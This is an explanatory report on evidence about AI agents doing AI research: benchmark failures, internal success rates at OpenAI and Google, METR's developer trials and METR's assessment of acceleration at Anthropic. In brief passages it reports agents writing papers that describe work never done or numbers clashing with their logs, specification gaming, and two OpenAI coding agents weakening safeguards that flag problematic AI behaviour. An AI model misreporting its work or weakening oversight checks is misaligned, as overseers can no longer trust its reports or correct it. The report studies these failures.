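Some agents also failed to recognize that a run had stopped. In a separate test with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, a training run crashed and its log stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times over the evening and noted that the time was stuck, but decided that the computer was probably slow to write to the file, and lost more than eight hours. Running several experiments at once made monitoring problems worse. One agent saw empty logs from three jobs, took this to mean they had failed, and cancelled all of them after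 52 minutes.

### The run that beat a published solution

The one success was on explaining predictions about time-series data, a task scored on two measures of quality. The agent scored 0.589 on the first, well above the published solution's 0.463. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the published solution (0.602) and the older method (0.573). The agent's scores were 1.27 and 0.87 times the published ones, an average of 1.07, which put it 7 percent ahead. Whether it beat the published solution depends on how much each measure matters.

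This is still an impressive result for 12 hours' work. The agent started with a good idea that differed from the deleted method, kept track of its results, changed one thing at a time and recovered from errors. But it didn't succeed reliably, as the other two attempts at the task failed to beat the older method.

To test whether agents lacked ideas, Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave them a general description of the deleted method. None of these runs beat the older methods on the main measures. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent described the method correctly in its plan, but its program never generated the artificial experience the method depends on. This run scored 71, compared with 4,102 for the published solution and 1,407 for the best attempt without the description.

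The team concluded that carrying out ideas was the bigger obstacle. The evidence is suggestive, but each task had only one run with the hint, and the hint did seem to help on materials text. The agent reached 83 percent of the published score there, compared with 49 percent in its best attempt without the hint.

The agents' own ideas were not very varied, either. In more than 20 runs on learning without forgetting, every agent combined the same two existing techniques under a different name. On the materials-text task, the original paper built a new dataset from thousands of documents, while the agents always wrote rules for spotting chemical terms. The agents would probably have benefited from better ideas as well as better execution.

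### Open questions, graded by the people who had studied them

ResearchGym and InnovationEval both give the agent a score to raise. In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had only a research question, six days and a generous budget, and had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had studied the same questions gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

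The agents' first ideas were reasonable and closely resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents tested them on small datasets picked by hand or made up, found no effect, and presented the null result as a discovery. A small test often misses a real effect. In the refusal project, for example, a rise in the refusal rate from 2 to 5 percent would mean only one or two more refusals among 50 harmless questions, which chance could easily hide. Someone who knows this would collect more questions before dropping the idea.

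Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 language model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human researchers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running the better experiments the papers needed.

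"Execution" therefore covers two skills. GPT-5, the oldest model in these studies, often could not get an experiment to run to the end in ResearchGym. The newer models in the case studies could, but they didn't recognise when an experiment was too weak to support a conclusion. Fable 5.1 may have made a similar mistake when it dropped SDPO. This failure is harder to spot because the code runs and produces a number. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a blog post on the case studies, argues that if the failure also proves hard to fix, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that agents can do would raise the overall pace only a little.

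### Other open problems and newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper on it would have to meet. The agents knew the conditions, could use the internet and had no time limit. None of their 135 papers met every condition.

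Honesty was the most common problem, and 114 papers failed the integrity check, often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that were inconsistent with its logs. All nine agents attempted the same 15 problems. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. Astra was also the automated judge, which may have worked in its favour. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, so the zero does not show how close the best papers came to passing. The 15 problems are quite different from inventing a training method, but the results suggest that the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval were not peculiar to that task.

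The best evidence on newer models comes from FrontierML, a benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026. Agents get 12 hours and access to H100 chips to work on open problems in machine learning, including self-distillation, the family of methods that SDPO belongs to. They cannot see how their work will finally be evaluated, so they have to devise their own measures of progress. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, none of the five models tested reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of its 25 problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average normalized score of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The difficulty therefore remains with newer models, though 12 hours is a short time for such problems.

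Agents can come up with new methods when results arrive quickly. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Fable introduced new changes, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training. The organisers of that test ran each solution 200 times. Averaging that many runs makes the result about 14 times less noisy than a single run, so there is little to gain from repeating a run in the hope of a lucky result. This is practical only because each training run is so short. In InnovationEval, repeating a 24-GPU-hour run 200 times would have taken 4,800 GPU-hours, more than an agent's entire budget.

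## Success rates on researchers' own tasks at OpenAI and Google

Benchmark designers choose problems they can score, but the tasks researchers give agents in an ordinary week may be vague, involve half-finished code, or have no correct answer to compare the result with. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how agents do at this kind of work inside the companies. Agents succeed at it far less often than you would expect from METR's time horizons, although part of the gap probably comes from differences in measurement.

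### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI published its first success rates on 6 September 2026. It drew a random sample of 2 percent of conversations from January to July and used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether the tasks in them had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. METR times people on most of its tasks, but nobody timed people on these. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

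Suppose the researcher in the refusal project asks an agent to find out why the counting program reports so many refusals, a task estimated to take a person three hours. The task is a success if the agent finds the bug and the corrected program works. The agent might instead start rewriting the training script, until the researcher tells it to look at the counting program. This is an intervention, which means that a human corrects or redirects an agent while it is working on a task. The task can still succeed, but the agent has not done it alone.

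OpenAI's September report counts tasks as successful whether or not a researcher had to intervene. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention. For example, if 40 out of 100 tasks succeed and 22 of those needed help, the success rate is 40 percent with a researcher's help and 18 percent without it.

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, this time with rates for success without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

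| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and rose even faster for the longer ones. But in October, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in each band.

### Watching a training run and writing inference code

Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

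Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, took the 25 percent success rate on inference coding tasks to mean that agents fail the other 75 percent. This overstates the failures, because the 25 percent covers only tasks that agents completed without an intervention. The other 75 percent includes tasks they completed after a correction.

The success rate for inference code is low, even though an agent running o1-preview had already beaten all nine experts at writing a fast kernel on RE-Bench. Much of the difference is probably that the kernel was a small, self-contained program judged on speed, while code that serves a company's models has to fit into a large system that other people are also changing, without breaking other parts of it.

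The 79 percent success rate across all monitoring tasks also doesn't show how often agents notice a rare crash or a slow drift in a model's behaviour, which matters more. Most training runs are fine most of the time, and a monitor that always reports "no problem" will be right whenever there is none. The ResearchGym agent that lost eight hours to a frozen log had been monitoring a run too.

An agent can also complete its task while causing damage that the success rate doesn't measure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in a separate incident report in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

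### What else could have raised the rates

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and they change those choices as they learn what agents do well. For example, someone who finds in March that agents are very bad at inference code but good at monitoring training runs will have them monitor more runs by October. OpenAI cautions that, for this reason, its figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

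Suppose that researchers delegate only these two kinds of work, and that the agents' success rates stay at the two figures above. If monitoring makes up 10 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 25, or about 30 percent. If monitoring grows to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall rate rises to about 47 percent. A change in the mix of tasks alone could therefore produce most of a rise like the one OpenAI reported.

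The mix of tasks changed between January and August. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, though high-level planning was still a minimal share. Because the success rates are grouped by task length, a shift towards shorter tasks cannot raise the rate within a band, but a shift towards easier kinds of work within the same band still can.

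Delegation can also bias the rates downwards. As researchers come to trust agents more, they may give them harder or vaguer tasks, and OpenAI's staff report that higher-level and longer tasks have become more common. The rates would then understate how much the agents have improved. Without a fixed set of tasks that OpenAI gives to each new model, we can't tell whether the upward or downward bias is larger.

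Researchers have also changed how they supervise agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak. A researcher supervising four agents will probably interrupt each one less often. Some tasks that would have succeeded with a small, perhaps unnecessary correction will then count as unassisted successes, and others will fail because nobody caught a mistake in time.

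The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If one task in five has no clear outcome and the agent succeeds on 46 percent of the rest, its true success rate could be from 37 to 57 percent. The true rate is probably below 46 percent, because agents do best on tasks with a test to pass or a job that either runs or crashes, and those are also the tasks whose outcome a classifier can most easily determine.

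Small samples add some noise. OpenAI's September chart omits points with fewer than 50 conversations or 50 users, but a rate near 50 percent from 50 conversations still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A change of a few points from one month to the next may therefore be due to chance, but the rise of more than 20 points in each band is too large to dismiss as noise.

Finally, OpenAI is grading its own products. It chose the classifier and the rules, and outsiders cannot read the conversations. It also updated its method for the November report, so the new rates can't be compared with September's. OpenAI acknowledges that success rates on researchers' tasks are complex to develop and validate. In the PaperBench study, an AI judge agreed least with human experts when deciding whether code was correct. The figures would be much more convincing if OpenAI had outside experts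 check the classifier's verdicts on a few hundred tasks, as Starace and colleagues did on a small scale for PaperBench.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Researchers who still needed a colleague's help would presumably have kept asking, so agents seem to have taken over a good deal of everyday troubleshooting.

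Despite the failures, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people described by The Rundown AI would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. An agent that fails more than half the time can be worth having if trying it takes a minute and its failures are easy to spot. The Rundown AI also reports that interviewees complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment.

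Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they involve and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26 percent is a share of all the work, including work that nobody gave to an agent. OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on tasks that researchers delegated, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company's agents are better.

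### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the companies' data into time horizons, focusing mainly on the 80% horizon, and compared them with forecasts based on METR's chart. One comparison estimates a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another uses *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that extrapolates the growth in horizons to a very rapid takeoff.

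| Benchmark-based estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| From ECI, for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From ECI, for the best model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

Only the last row has a length in hours. Naam puts the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Dividing by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. Taken literally, the Google figure means that an agent would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes.

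Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that people remain involved even where AI is automating parts of the work, which is consistent with such a short horizon. The two companies' separate records give horizons within a few minutes of each other, so a quirk in OpenAI's classifier is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

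### Checking the 12 minutes

OpenAI's two October rates allow a rough check. The geometric midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. The success rate is 46 percent in the shorter band, or odds of 0.85 to 1, and 35 percent in the longer band, or odds of 0.54 to 1. Doubling the length of a task therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.58. METR's formula assumes that this factor is the same at every length.

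An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which is 4.7 times the odds for a 2.8-hour task. If halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 1.58, reaching 4 to 1 takes about 3.4 halvings, from 2.8 hours to 16 minutes. That is in the same range as Naam's 12 minutes. Using 16 minutes instead of 12 would lower the ratio in the table's last row from 133 to about 100.

The result is fragile, however, because it extrapolates a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the rate in the longer band had been 37 percent instead of 35, the 80% horizon would be 9 or 10 minutes, and at 33 percent it would be 24 minutes. An AI classifier could easily be off by two points in either direction.

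The same calculation for March also helps with Naam's second claim, that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is growing dramatically more slowly than the forecasts predict:

| Calculated from OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 80% horizon has barely moved, as Naam says, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon lagged because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which holds it down, as METR has warned can happen with its method. Judging progress by the 80% horizon alone would miss most of what changed at OpenAI between March and October.

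The gap between researchers' own tasks and the benchmarks is also smaller at a 50% success rate. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks, taken as a 40-hour working week, is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated here.

### Objections to the comparison

One of three objections Naam records from critics is that ECI might not be the ideal measure to compare with. Horizons estimated from ECI are not direct measurements on long tasks, but METR's measurement of GPT-6 Astra allows a comparison that doesn't rely on ECI. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as in METR's original study, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This agrees well with the first row of Naam's table, and suggests that the 26.7 hours in the last row is too high for OpenAI's models and that the ratios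 of 133 and 177 overstate the gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain why OpenAI's researchers get less out of their agents than they would from the best model, but it cannot explain a 33-fold gap for matching models. ECI scores also show little sign of such a lead, since GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Naam would like to test the idea directly but argues that Anthropic has not released data that is detailed and good enough.

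The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, is stronger. Most of METR's longer tasks have been completed by at least one person, so when an agent fails one, the task was usually feasible. Tasks from real research may not be. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to train a model to give no harmful answers without making it refuse any harmless questions. There may be no training method that achieves this, but the failure would still count against the agent.

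A modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If one in five tasks of every length were impossible, agents would have succeeded in October on 57.5 percent of the feasible tasks in the shorter band and about 44 percent of those in the longer one. The same calculation as before then gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes on feasible tasks, compared with 16 minutes on all tasks. If one in ten were impossible, the horizon on feasible tasks would be 26 minutes. Classifier mistakes can have a similar effect, because even a perfect agent couldn't score above 90 percent if the classifier marked one in ten successes as failures.

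Forty-four minutes is still about a tenth of the 7 to 10 hours implied by METR's results, so impossible tasks alone would not explain the gap. Differences in how well the humans know the code could explain much of the rest. METR times people who are new to the code, and it found that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, without saying how well that human knows the code. If the estimates refer to its own experienced staff, a task in its 12-minute range might take one of METR's contractors between one hour and three and a half. That would cut the 33-fold gap to somewhere between 2 and 7.

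Errors in METR's own human times matter less here. Even the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler calculated would only bring 33 down to 14.

Even with these corrections, Naam's main point holds: anyone who uses METR's chart to judge how long a job they can safely hand over will overestimate it by a wide margin. But the evidence doesn't establish that the chart is wrong. A 50% horizon measured on clean tasks, with newcomers as the human baseline, is a different quantity from an extrapolated 80% horizon on whatever tasks researchers happened to delegate, so both could be accurate.

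### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Benchmark scoring is another likely reason for the gap. Code usually succeeds on a benchmark if it passes the tests, but a researcher also has to be able to use it. METR compared the two standards in an August 2025 research update on algorithmic and holistic evaluation. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' developers on 38 percent of the tasks. When people reviewed the work as they would a colleague's, they found none of it ready to add to the project.

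The code often did what it was supposed to do, but it fell short on things the tests didn't check, such as whether the agent had written adequate tests of its own, followed the project's formatting rules and kept the code easy to maintain. METR estimated that even the versions that passed, which an automatic scorer would have recorded as complete successes, would need another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time on average, about a third of what the whole task would have taken an experienced developer.

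Eighteen tasks and one model from early 2025 are too little evidence to tell how large this effect is now. Newer agents probably write tidier code, and formatting is easy to check and fix automatically. But the effect could help explain why OpenAI's success rates are lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons. If an agent at OpenAI produces a working program and the researcher sends it back for better tests, the researcher has intervened and the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, while the same program would pass on most of METR's tasks.

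How much this matters depends on what happens to the code afterwards. A script that plots one result and is never run again only has to be correct. Other engineers will have to read and change inference and serving code for years, so reviewers have good reason to reject a version that merely works. Monitoring a training run often involves no new code. Differences in review standards may therefore explain some of the gap between 25 percent and 79 percent at OpenAI, along with any difference in task difficulty.

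## Whether agents speed up research: METR's developer trial and Anthropic assessment

An agent can succeed at many tasks without making research much faster. Someone still has to describe each task, check the result and fix any mistakes, and the rest of the project may take as long as before. OpenAI's success rates therefore can't show how much sooner its researchers finish. Measuring that requires comparing their work with work done without AI, or with less capable AI. METR has made such comparisons by timing individual developers and by measuring how fast a whole company's models improve.

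### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers picked real tasks from their own projects and described each one in advance. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task. Unlike OpenAI's researchers, who can choose what to delegate, the developers therefore couldn't reserve AI for the tasks that suited it.

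Tasks in METR's developer trial took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to a later METR update (2026). But the developers thought AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the code for the forum LessWrong describes how they lost some of their time. They expected to regain much of the lost speedup by turning on a bell that rings when the AI finishes. The AI also kept breaking the same simple coding conventions, and the participant had to fix the code each time.

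The slowdown is poor evidence about current agents because the tools date from early 2025 and the developers knew their code very well. Like the maintainers on METR's repair jobs, they were probably already fast, which left an assistant less room to help. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up matters more for later research. If experienced people can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster or slower, their estimates of how much faster it makes them deserve little trust.

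### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
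| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI than they did in early 2025, but it treats these numbers as very weak evidence of how much faster.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose this developer has one such task, plus five that take two hours each with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12. But if the developer holds back the long task, the remaining work takes ten hours either way, and the trial would show no benefit.

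METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, filled in the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favored AI, and estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent. This figure is not meant as a best guess, but it suggests that the missing data would have to be very different from the rest to hide a very large gain.

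METR's pilot study with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 avoids some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI, but for the same reason it can't measure the gain over working without AI. Surveys are cheaper than trials. In May 2026 METR (2026) published one that asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced, and called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. That month METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and partly because people answer such questions badly.

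### Speeding up half the work

Even a reliable measurement of how much agents speed up coding would not show how much they speed up research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose the refusal project takes ten working days, five of them spent on coding. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, those five days shrink to half a day and the project takes five and a half days, which is about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time, the project would still take five days, so the speedup can never exceed a factor of two.

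In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Making coding ten times faster speeds up research overall by a factor of 3.6 if coding makes up 80 percent of the work, and 5.3 if it makes up 90 percent. As coding gets faster, the time spent on other work soon matters more than further gains in coding speed.

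The formula applies only if a project needs the same mix of work as before. In practice, people do more of whatever has become quicker to do. The researcher might write extra checks for the counting program, or test five chatbots instead of one. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had started to choose different kinds of tasks because of AI. Such changes can improve research without making any one task faster, or they can produce a lot of unnecessary code.

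Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's original time-horizon paper, argues that the increase still implies a large gain, though others at METR disagree. In every economic model Kwa tried, Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier.

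In a simple model of this kind, the gain in research output depends heavily on the quality of the code. Suppose output is the square root of the amount of useful code multiplied by the square root of all other inputs. If the amount of code grows eightfold, all of it is useful and the other inputs stay the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of all the code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output doubles. If three quarters is padding, output grows by a factor of about 1.4.

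### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Another approach is to measure what the research produces, which at an AI company is better models, instead of hours or lines of code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach, with access that outsiders rarely get. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

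METR's argument starts from scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic uses to rate its models, including unreleased ones. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

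Models can improve because developers train them with more compute or find better methods. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which leaves better methods as the main source of the extra progress.

The methods improved faster, and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. A slope of 1.9 means the pace increased by 0.9 times its former level. Eighty percent of that increase is 0.72, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. METR calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

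AI achieved this mainly by helping people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's overall conclusion allows a wider range than the statistical interval. METR believes Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, on which agents do best. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

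### Other explanations for the steeper line

If Anthropic put far more computation than usual into Claude Mythos Preview, scores would jump once and then rise at the old rate, but a straight line drawn through the jump would still look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this explanation is possible if one looks only at public models. The newer internal models make it much harder to defend, because they also lie above the old trend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

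The forum writer dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change of slope began ten weeks later. On those figures, the jump accounts for about a quarter to a third of the acceleration METR measured, and the rest is a real change of pace. These fits are rough because the data are sparse. dprkay also notes that METR's statement about compute may mean only that compute did not begin growing faster, which would be consistent with one unusually large model.

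A more serious objection is that Anthropic's acceleration could be the same effect of reinforcement learning that OpenAI saw a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best ECI scores also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI likewise found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's own trend did not steepen until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak in 2024.

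This account is consistent with METR's view that other factors were at work in late 2025. But METR explains the high pace since then differently, and the published scores can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's trend stayed steep after 2024 without much help from agents, so Anthropic's trend could stay steep under either explanation.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analyses, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier figures were understated, and Anthropic had really been gaining 21 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, the recent 29 points would be an acceleration by a factor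 of only 1.4.

Anthropic has also been hiring. By dprkay's count, one of the eleven researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor in the acceleration, and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third favored an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks.

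The published argument is therefore strongest at its first step, where readers can see the AECI scores and fit their own trend lines. For the claims about compute and about AI's share of the acceleration, they have to rely on METR's judgment. Publishing everything would not have settled the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most but not all of the METR staff on the project endorsed the estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration.

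There are some reasons to trust that judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

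Small differences around a factor of two matter because of Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company considers progress dramatically accelerated once it observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Brinsa, the risk report that Anthropic published in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

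The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording implied more certainty than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra believes that Anthropic has now also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the assessment came out in the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, which gave the company commercial reasons to care how its progress looked.

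### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how large that speedup would have to be.

Cotra starts from two sources of progress, training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute's contribution stays the same, doubling the total pace requires better methods to supply one and a half times the old pace, or three times what they supplied before. If methods had supplied two thirds of the old pace, their contribution would need to be 2.5 times as large. She allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

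Finding better methods takes chips for experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine like code and everything else in the square-root model above. If the number of chips grows no faster than before, finding better methods 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labor from researchers. She raises this to about 10 times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is fast. She compares this to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

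The result depends heavily on the starting point. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, and compute and methods contributing equally, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and labor would have to increase by a factor of only 3.2. Cotra finds support for the higher number in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12. Given METR's 2025 trial, such reports are weak evidence.

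Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes more modestly that if extra labor from AI really did double the pace of progress, a shortage of chips for experiments has not held it back as strongly as some economists expected, though it may later.

### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale of automation to assess who does the research rather than how fast it goes. It found that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

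IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26 percent figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work.

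Having one Claude model check another is a weak safeguard, because both may misjudge Claude's work in the same way. The steep rise is also partly a result of how the scale is divided. If many tasks were just below the level at which Claude leads, a moderate improvement could have moved many of them up to it within a few months. The rise shows that people's role changed quickly, but not that Claude's ability grew 26-fold.

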